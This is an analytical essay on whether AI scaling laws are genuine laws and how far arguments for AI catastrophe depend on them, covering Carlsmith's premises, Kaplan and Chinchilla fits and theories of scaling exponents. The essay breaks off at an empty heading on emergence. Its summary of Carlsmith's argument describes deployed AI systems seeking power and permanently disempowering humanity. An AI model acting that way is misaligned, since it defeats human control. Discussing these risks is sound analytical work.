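# How law-like AI scaling trends are, and how much arguments for AI catastrophe can rest on them

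## The premise, its three forms, and what would make it a law

AI scaling trends are regular relationships between the resources that go into an AI system and how well it performs. The best-studied are in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When developers train these models with more computing power and more text, the models' errors in predicting new text shrink along a smooth curve. Researchers call the formulas they fit to these curves "scaling laws".

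Several arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that AI systems will keep gaining abilities, including dangerous ones. The usual evidence is that they have gained abilities regularly so far. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of regularity. Planets move regularly because of gravity, but world population also followed a steep, smooth curve for much of the twentieth century before its growth slowed.

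### Training, loss and straight lines

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model computes a probability for every possible next word in a piece of text. Only a few words are likely to follow "the cat jumped on the", an example from Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). A learning procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that came next, and repeats this for trillions of words in the largest models. Pretraining loss, sometimes called log-perplexity, is the average error that remains on text held back from training, so lower is better. Loss is logarithmic. A model with a loss of 3 is about as unsure as someone picking among twenty equally likely words, and a loss of 2 corresponds to about seven.

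Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward the model for good results, such as correct answers or working code. They then test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school contest problems, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, also extrapolated from scaling trends. It said that if the trends continued, bigger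 models alone would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning, and the field would probably need new algorithms.

The curves relating loss to scale are power laws, which have the form y = axᵏ. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, the area of a square is a power law of its side with k = 2, so doubling the side quadruples the area. For loss, k is negative, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite values from −0.07 to −0.35 across tasks such as vision, language and audio. Halving the loss takes about seven times the scale when k is −0.35, but about 20,000 times the scale when k is −0.07.

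People usually plot power laws on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies by the same factor (1, 10, 100 and so on). Taking logarithms of both sides of y = ax^k gives log y = log a + k log x, which is a straight line with slope k. A quantity that multiplies by a fixed factor every year also makes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against the date. People who talk about "straight lines on a graph" may mean either kind, but a power law relates error to resources, while the second kind of line relates a quantity only to the date, which doesn't cause the change.

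### The argument and its arrival premise

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most explicit versions of the argument for catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (scientific research, say, or hacking or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model fairly accurately what gaining power over people would lead to.
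2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, for instance more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
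6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Scaling trends bear mainly on premise 1, the arrival premise that AI with dangerous abilities will come and will keep coming as research continues. In 2021 Carlsmith gave it a probability of about 65%, and gave all six premises together about 5%. He had raised the total to above 10% by May 2022. He estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so certainty about arrival would have raised his 2021 total only to about 8%, the combined probability of the other five. If he had put arrival at 10%, the level below which a forecaster would seem to him "weirdly confident", and kept his other estimates, the total would have been under 1%.

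Carlsmith spent little time defending the 65%. He cited a public forecasting site, a survey of experts whose answers he called inconsistent, and a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that extrapolates scaling trends in machine learning, using the human brain as an anchor. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, lists the arrival of the relevant systems under "preconditions" and words it even more loosely, saying that they will come in the not-too-distant future.

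### Eventual, dated and specific claims

"Dangerously capable AI will arrive" can mean at least three things. The eventual claim is that someone will someday build AI with catastrophic abilities if research continues. The dated claim is that such AI will arrive within a stated period if present trends continue. The specific claim is that we can predict which dangerous ability will appear at which scale. A slowdown that disproves the dated claim may not disprove the eventual claim, so it matters which claim an argument depends on.

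Carlsmith dates his claim to 2070, but he says that his main arguments need no particular period and that he picked the year because many readers can expect to live to see it. His underlying claim is an eventual one, that absent catastrophe, deliberate choice or "other disruption of scientific progress", humans will probably become able to build agents that rival or exceed them. His grounds for this have little to do with scaling curves. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and the brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Computers face none of these limits, and that would still be true if every scaling trend stopped.

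Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the eventual claim more forcefully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they refuse to say when it will come true. On the book's website, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also point out how much forecasts have changed. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 a year after that.

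They also don't tie the arrival of superintelligence to a particular method. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* they write that their warning is about superintelligence, and that they discuss large language models because those are what currently works. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* they base their claim on the field's record of overcoming obstacles, citing image recognition in 2012, the board game Go in 2016, and fluent text in 2020. They argue that researchers will go on to the next obstacle unless humanity forbids the research.

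A sceptic might reply that the list deserves little weight by itself, because a list of obstacles that researchers overcame cannot include the ones that will hold them up. Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer, since private investment in AI in 2025 was more than twenty times its 2012 level and many more people now work on the remaining obstacles. But their claim that superintelligence will arrive has no deadline, so no number of disappointing years could refute it. The claim also doesn't depend on any particular method, which creates a problem later in their argument. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, quotes the book's thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". If language models stalled and a quite different method produced superintelligence in 2060, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right about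 its arrival but would need a new argument that it was dangerous.

The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that a stall in scaling would probably cause little delay, because the leading companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, and scaling would then resume where it left off. Past changes of method often did work like this. But the claim that scaling would resume within a few months needs more support than the claim that it would resume eventually.

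Aschenbrenner's argument depends directly on the dated claim. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher, and said that believing this required only believing in straight lines on a graph. He counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute", which combines training compute with the gains from algorithms that get the same performance from less compute. Training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms had added about as much again. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, along with improvements such as turning a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot. He expected about 5 more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027.

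A forecast date therefore comes from dividing the orders of magnitude still needed by the orders gained per year. Aschenbrenner acknowledges how much the date depends on how fast inputs grow. Spending cannot keep multiplying once a single computing cluster costs a noticeable share of the economy, and he concludes that if the present build-up does not produce human-level AI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out". Five orders of magnitude take four or five years at his rates. The same five orders would take 33 to 50 years at the pace he gives for Moore's law in its best days, 1 to 1.5 orders per decade.

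*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, also depends on the dated claim. The forecast behind it, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), extends a trend in time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The forecast uses a stricter version with 80% reliability, which then stood at 15 minutes. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon an AI would need to out-code the best engineers ran from one month to 1,200 years. Those endpoints differ by a factor of 14,400, or about fourteen doublings, which would take a little over five years at the forecast's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. An exponential trend therefore turns huge uncertainty about the target into modest uncertainty about the date, but only while the trend stays steady. The group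 behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, accepts part of this criticism. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, it denies relying too heavily on straight lines but calls one "a great place for a forecast to start".

None of these authors needs the specific claim. A developer who wanted to have safeguards ready before training a model of a given size would need it, but it is the least well supported of the three. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. The weak hypothesis is testable, because the curve could flatten. The strong hypothesis is not, in their view, because nobody says which ability will appear or when, so no result can count against it. An engineer could think they are right about the strong hypothesis as they state it and still expect abilities to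 improve. That is a fair position, but it relies on the dated or the eventual claim.

Writers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Aschenbrenner puts it on anyone who thinks a decade of algorithmic progress will suddenly halt. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that assumptions of sustained rapid growth need strong evidence of their own, because fast growth so often slows. Thorstad is disputing a narrower claim than the arrival premise, namely that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people at an accelerating rate. His argument mostly doesn't affect the eventual claim, which doesn't require acceleration, but it is a stronger objection to the dated claim, which requires sustained growth.

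### From inputs to dangerous abilities

Between a company's spending and a dangerous machine there are several steps:

inputs (compute, data, research) → pretraining loss → abilities → dangerous abilities

Each arrow can fail separately. Loss might keep falling while abilities stall, or abilities might grow in coding and mathematics but lag in whatever a takeover would require. RL complicates the picture because it improves abilities without going through pretraining loss. The chain also depends on a step before the first arrow, the growth of inputs, which turns the relation between compute and error into a trend over time. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and loss follows compute with an exponent of −0.07 (ignoring the floor that fitted formulas usually include), loss falls by about 8% a year. If companies stop enlarging their training runs, the yearly fall from this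 source stops, even though the power law still holds.

### Four tests for a law

Four questions help to place each of these links between a law of physics and a run of luck.

Laws differ in whether their constants stay the same across settings. In the gas law, pV = NkT, the constant k is the same for helium as for nitrogen, provided the gas is thin enough. The economists' law of demand, by which higher demand for a good raises its price when supply is fixed, gives a direction but no universal number, since the prices of bread and concert tickets respond differently. Ecology's area law for islands, discussed in *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011), falls in between. It relates the number of species S to an island's area A by a power law, S = cAᶻ, where c and z depend on the kind of animal and the group of islands. Neural scaling laws look more like the island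 law than the gas law, because their exponents vary fivefold between tasks.

One test of whether a regularity is a law is whether it follows from a deeper theory. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in astronomical data, and Newton later derived them from gravitation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm as regularities that were found before they were explained, and predicts that deep learning will yield more empirical laws as it matures. Economics offers a weaker kind of derivation. Thorstad reports that the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The comparison explains why the number should fall, but nobody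 could have used it to calculate those figures.

Neural scaling has candidate theories, but none is settled. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives it from the statistics of language, through a chain of theorems starting from Zipf's law (a few words are very common and most are rare). On that account, the power law comes from the text, whatever the model's design. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that transformers, the standard type of language model, showed scaling laws when trained to predict random walks on networks, even where the data had no power-law structure. So power laws in language may be enough to produce neural scaling, but they can't be the only cause. The lack of a settled theory matters for forecasting because you can usually use a theory to work out where its law should stop holding. Newton's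 theory of gravity, for example, implies that planets stray slightly from Kepler's ellipses because they pull on one another.

A scaling trend would be more law-like if we knew the range in which it holds. Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends on entering glass or water, holds for materials that have the same optical properties in every direction, and physicists know which ones do. Researchers studying population growth did not know the limits of their trend. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one famous model, published in 1960, predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. The actual population that year was a little over eight billion. The model's curve had fitted well, but the fit gave no indication of where it would fail. Aschenbrenner notes that AI scaling has looked consistent over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective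 compute. That is an impressive range, but it does not show where the trend will end.

A trend is more like a law if it would continue without people working to sustain it. Planets stay in their orbits without anyone's effort. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, survived an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money. In AI scaling, the growth of compute fails this test because it depends on decisions to spend, but the relation between compute and loss might pass, as a fact about learning from data.

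### Other things being equal

A regularity can fail some of these tests without being an accident. Many regularities fall between strict laws and accidents, and philosophers of science call them *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Much of biology and economics consists of them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright says a good deal of physics does too, and her example is Snell's law.

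The phrase covers two conditions. A comparative law requires other factors to stay constant. For example, a gas expands when heated at constant pressure. An exclusive law requires disturbing factors to be absent, such as the law that planets follow ellipses if only the sun pulls on them. Some exclusive laws come with a complete list of the disturbances, but a law like "birds can fly" cannot, because there is no limit to the things that might stop a bird from flying.

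A law without a complete list of exceptions is false if stated without an "other things being equal" clause, but with the clause it may mean only that the thing happens except when it doesn't. The philosopher Marc Lange illustrates this risk with someone who claims to run a four-minute mile and adds a condition after each failure: not on this track, not on sunny Tuesdays in March. Lange thinks real sciences avoid the problem because their practitioners share an understanding of which disturbances count, namely those that come up often enough and matter enough. Economists, for example, can ignore comet strikes, which would upset the relation between supply and price but are too rare to count.

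AI forecasts contain both conditions that can be checked and conditions vague enough to excuse any failed prediction. Lifland and Jurkovic begin their forecast by assuming no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains. Anyone can check whether those conditions held. Carlsmith's "other disruption of scientific progress" is closer to the second kind, because a long enough stall could always count as a disruption. Some of the events Lifland and Jurkovic exclude are also not freak events, since governments do intervene in industries they think dangerous and supply chains do break. Excluding them may make the forecast true, but someone who wants to know what will actually happen has to account for them. Lifland partly did so by allowing for factors outside his two models, such as geopolitics. The models gave median dates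 of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and his overall judgment was 2030.

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, two philosophers of science, offer a way to grade such laws without listing every exception. They ask whether a relation still holds under intervention, when someone changes one variable and leaves alone everything that does not depend on it. The wider the range of interventions under which a relation holds, the more law-like it is. Developers can test the link from compute to loss this way by training a small model and a large one on the same text and comparing them. They can't do the same for a trend over calendar time, because they can't change the year while holding spending fixed.

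## From training compute to prediction error

To measure a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss, and fit a curve to the results. Then they extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger model, train that model, and compare its loss with the prediction. The check matters because several curves can fit the small models about equally well but predict different losses for the large one, as the two best-known scaling laws for language models did.

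### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the best size for a model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They found a power law for each resource, provided that the other resources were plentiful:

- parameters (N): L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
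- tokens (D): L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- compute (C, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP): L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

The formulas implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly that. By early 2022 the largest models had up to 530 billion parameters, and most of them had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

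Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this using the compute budget of Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model. Their curves implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

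Kaplan's team went wrong partly in how it set the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers reduce this rate as training proceeds, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule of reductions for every model, so a loss recorded partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Many of the team's models also had under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann's team found that the trend in the best achievable loss bends slightly as compute grows, so projections from small models differ from projections from large ones. Later researchers found that the way parameters are counted also contributed to the disagreement. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reproduced it in two-layer models by changing whether the count includes the table that turns tokens into numbers.

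Kaplan's curves looked smooth over many orders of magnitude, and the error about model size could not be seen in them. By contrast, Hoffmann's team made a risky prediction about a model over four times larger than any they had fitted, and it proved correct.

### What a lower loss costs

Hoffmann's team fitted a single formula to model size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

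To get from this to a law for compute, note that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best split is the point where making the model 1% larger lowers the second term by exactly as much as the matching cut in data raises the third. That happens when

aA/N^a = bB/D^b.

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Combining this with C ≈ 6ND makes the best N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). Substituting either one back into its own term gives the same power of C, so

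L(C) = E + K C^(−k), where k = ab/(a+b).

The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss, and halving it takes 2^(1/k) times as much compute. With Hoffmann's exponents, k is about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

That number did not hold up when the same data were reanalysed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper by reading each dot's position and colour from the image file. Their fit gave E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, so k is about 0.178 and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. The standard error on each exponent is 0.02. If both exponents are off by that much in the same direction, the multiplier could be as low as 40 or as high as 62.

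Besiroglu's team noticed that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors then traced the problem to a setting that made the fitting program stop too early. The original formula also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper. So the refit changes the constants a good deal but strengthens the advice about model size.

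For example, the refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Fifty times Chinchilla's compute is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range Aschenbrenner quotes for GPT-4, and would lower the loss to about 1.90. This is equivalent to guessing among about 6.7 equally likely tokens instead of 7.2, with a floor near 6.2. The original fit puts the floor lower and leaves about 0.23 of reducible loss at Chinchilla's size, so the two fits disagree substantially about how much further the loss can fall.

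### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the usual graphs make these numbers look better than they are. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that both axes in Kaplan's graphs are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner, so its steepness on the page is meaningless. On the compute graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. If accuracy is one divided by loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would usually call a problem intractable if its compute requirements grew this fast. In Ord's view, better algorithms don't change this, because they reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve by the same factor and leave the curve as steep as before.

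Ord's 20th power depends on Kaplan's formula, which has no term for irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving this term out can make exponents look less than half as large as they are. With the term included, compute grows as roughly the sixth power of one over the reducible loss, which is still steep but much less so than Ord's figure. Hoffmann's compute curve bends slightly on logarithmic axes, just as a power law plus a constant floor would. Ord instead takes the bend as a sign that scaling is even worse than a power law.

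Ord himself gives the main reply to the pessimistic reading: compute has grown exponentially too. He cites estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. At fourfold growth, a 50-fold increase takes a little under three years, or about a year and a half if better algorithms are counted too. So the reducible loss can halve at a steady pace even though each halving needs 50 times as much compute as the one before.

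Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates how compute accumulates when physical resources stay constant from year to year. On Lu's formula, a developer whose efficiency never improved would need 49 years to accumulate 50 times its starting compute. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, a rate researchers once measured for image recognition, the same increase would take a little over six years. The steepness Ord describes is real, and the reply to it holds only while inputs or efficiency keep multiplying.

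### Where the exponents might come from

Kaplan's team compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its individual molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explains the formulas as molecular theory explains the gas law. Several groups have since tried to find one.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw format allows. Photographs of faces, for example, fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns. If the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, and a network with N parameters approximates the right answer by cutting this surface into about N pieces, then the width of each piece shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation within each piece is roughly proportional to the square of the width.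 A squared-error loss squares that error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the prediction in artificial tasks where they could control d, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. For language, Kaplan's measured exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions under the theory, while the refitted exponent of 0.348 would imply between 11 and 12.

In a different theory, presented in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, or quanta, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out the derivation step by step. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, then the total frequency of the skills not yet learned is a power law in the number already learned, and so is the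 reducible loss. A larger model can hold more skills, and a larger dataset contains enough examples to learn rarer ones.

Michaud's team confirmed this on toy datasets and found tentative support in language models. The theory also links the two exponents, because rare skills take longer to learn. If the size exponent is a, the data exponent should be a/(1+a). Hoffmann's original size exponent of 0.34 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 in the same fit. The refit, which corrected a fitting error, gives a prediction of 0.26, well below the measured 0.37 (standard error 0.02). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for training steps, where the theory predicts the size exponent well but usually puts the steps exponent too low.

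*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the size exponent by geometry. A model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. Language has far more concepts than a model has dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. When many directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. If the overlaps cause the errors, the loss should fall as 1/m across a wide range of concept frequencies. Across four families of openly available models, the measured exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

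A match like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because other mechanisms could also give an exponent near 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the measurements concern a model's output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It proposes testing whether the amount of overlap predicts how the loss responds to changes in the model's width or the data's statistics.

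Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend this to claim that the exponents are the same for all current language models and only the coefficients depend on the data and design. They argue that loss falls as one over width, as one over depth, and as one over the cube root of training time. A transformer's parameter count grows as its width squared times its depth, so with the best proportions the size exponent is 1/3. The data exponent is also 1/3, because a model that sees each token once needs more data to train for longer. The formula for k then gives 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, which is between the two estimates from the Chinchilla data.

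The cube root comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives it for cases where only a few next tokens are likely. As the model grows more confident, the training signal that corrects it weakens, so the loss falls more and more slowly. That paper places the bottleneck in the output layer, while *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) places it in the attention layers, which select the earlier words that matter for a prediction. Both papers arrive at the same exponent, but the different locations suggest that the mechanism is not yet settled. Liu and Gore find that their formula fits the Chinchilla data and two other collections of models, but say it needs further verification.

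Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their theory, more data help mainly by letting a model use words from further back. They measure two properties of a text without fitting anything to the scaling curve. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with the length n of the context, as n^(−γ). They estimate the second from the losses of trained models, because a text has too many possible contexts to count directly. With P training tokens, random noise in the counts is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only out to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). With context of that length, the loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

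This gives a data exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Models that the team trained from scratch matched both predictions well. This is probably the most demanding test any of these theories has passed, since the prediction had no adjustable constants. But the models used only a few tens of tokens of context, and the team leaves open whether the theory holds for leading models, which can take in over 100,000.

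Both of Cagnetta's exponents are about half, or less than half, of Liu and Gore's 1/3. The two theories may apply at different scales, since Liu and Gore's formula is for large, well-trained models and they leave out runs with too little data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* offers mixed evidence. It trained small models on simpler and simpler imitations of English, and the size exponent shifted steadily, which counts against fixed exponents. The data exponent stayed fairly stable, but near 0.5 instead of 1/3. If both exponents are 1/3, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. If the data exponent is 0.141 instead, it takes about 1,100 times.

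### Bends, tuning and data

Some scaling curves are not single power laws at all. In 2023 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a "broken" scaling law, made of several straight segments on logarithmic axes with smooth bends between them. With one bend it reads

y = A + B x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend this formula to several quantities that change at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Their formula also covers cases where increasing a quantity first helps and then hurts, as when a model trains on the same text for so long that it memorises it. They report that it extrapolates considerably more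 accurately than earlier formulas across many kinds of tasks.

Each bend in a broken power law adds three constants, which researchers can estimate only from training runs that come near the bend. They can therefore use the law to describe a bend that has begun, but not to predict one well beyond the largest model so far.

Even when a trend has no bends, the choice of formula affects predictions. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. On one large set of training runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models and under half when predicting larger datasets. For the most distant predictions, the two formulas' errors were almost equal.

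Tuning matters more than any of these choices, at least for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings, which helps explain why laws fitted to small models have had a reputation for being unreliable.

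Even with good tuning, long extrapolations remained unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. Far enough beyond the data, the predicted loss depends mostly on that value.

Changing the training text has had a milder effect on the trade-off between model size and data. Hoffmann's team repeated part of their analysis on general web text and on computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly equal rates. Besiroglu's team cite a later study in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text. A developer who changes the mix of data can therefore expect another power law, but has to measure its constants again.

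### The four tests applied

The first test is whether the constants stay the same across settings. The curve has kept its general shape for English, code and even random walks, but its constants have varied. Besiroglu's team revised the estimated data exponent by more than a quarter without any new training runs. For now the relation resembles the ecological law relating an island's area to its number of species. If Liu and Gore are right, it will look more like a law of physics, in which the exponents are fixed but the coefficients depend on the material.

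Attempts to derive scaling trends from a deeper theory have improved a lot since 2020. Cagnetta's team can calculate an exponent from two properties of the text without fitting anything to the learning curve it describes, although they need trained models to measure one of those properties. That is still more than was possible with the fishing-pond account of drug research. But the leading theories contradict each other about how much the data matter, and nobody has shown which of them holds for the largest models.

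The range over which the laws hold is harder to establish. Kaplan's team calculated where their own laws had to fail. Above around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed. GPT-4 used roughly 10 to 45 times that much compute, by the estimates that Aschenbrenner quotes. The contradiction arose mostly because Kaplan's team mistakenly recommended adding data slowly. If data grow as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann's team recommended, the losses predicted by the two laws fall at almost the same rate. Kaplan's limit was the only clear one that researchers had derived for these laws, and no agreed limit has replaced it. Forecasts have been accurate for models several times larger than those used to fit the laws, which is much less than a thousandfold.

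The last test is whether the trend needs people to sustain it. The relation itself doesn't, in that a given amount of well-used compute yields about the same loss whatever people hope for. But using compute well takes a lot of work, and a failure to do so could become an excuse for any failed prediction, like the conditions that Lange's runner keeps adding. Lourie's team offer a partial safeguard. Close to the best settings, the losses from randomly chosen settings follow a known statistical pattern, so researchers can check whether they have tuned a model properly before they blame a failed prediction on poor tuning.

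The relation between training compute and loss is therefore a good *ceteris paribus* law for moderate extrapolations, and developers can test it by intervention, as Hoffmann's team did with Chinchilla. But even a perfect forecast that the loss will fall from 1.97 to 1.90 would not show what the better model can do.

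## From prediction error to abilities

Suppose that a task takes ten steps, that one wrong step spoils the result, and that a model's chance of getting a step right does not depend on the other steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising per-step accuracy to 95% raises that to about 60%, but the same 15-point improvement from 50% to 65% raises it only from 0.1% to 1.3%. Someone who tested only the whole task would conclude that the earlier models lacked the ability and that it appeared suddenly a model or two later.

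The effect is stronger for longer tasks. On a task with a hundred steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task less than 1% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 37% of the time. Real tasks are less strict than this, because a model can sometimes notice a mistake and go back. But many useful or dangerous tasks do involve long chains of steps, most of which have to work.

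Averaging also hides changes in ability, because an ability may depend on very few of the tokens in the test text. Suppose 1% of the tokens are decisive steps in mathematical arguments. If the model's probability for the right token at those steps rises from 20% to 54%, its loss on them falls by about 1, but its average loss falls by only 0.01. Slightly better guesses about punctuation throughout the text could lower the average by the same amount without changing the model's mathematical ability.

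Scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 35% will choose it if three wrong answers share the rest equally, but not if one of them gets 40%. As a model improves, it may give more probability to both the right answer and the most plausible wrong one, so its score can stall while its predictions get better.

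### The dispute over emergence

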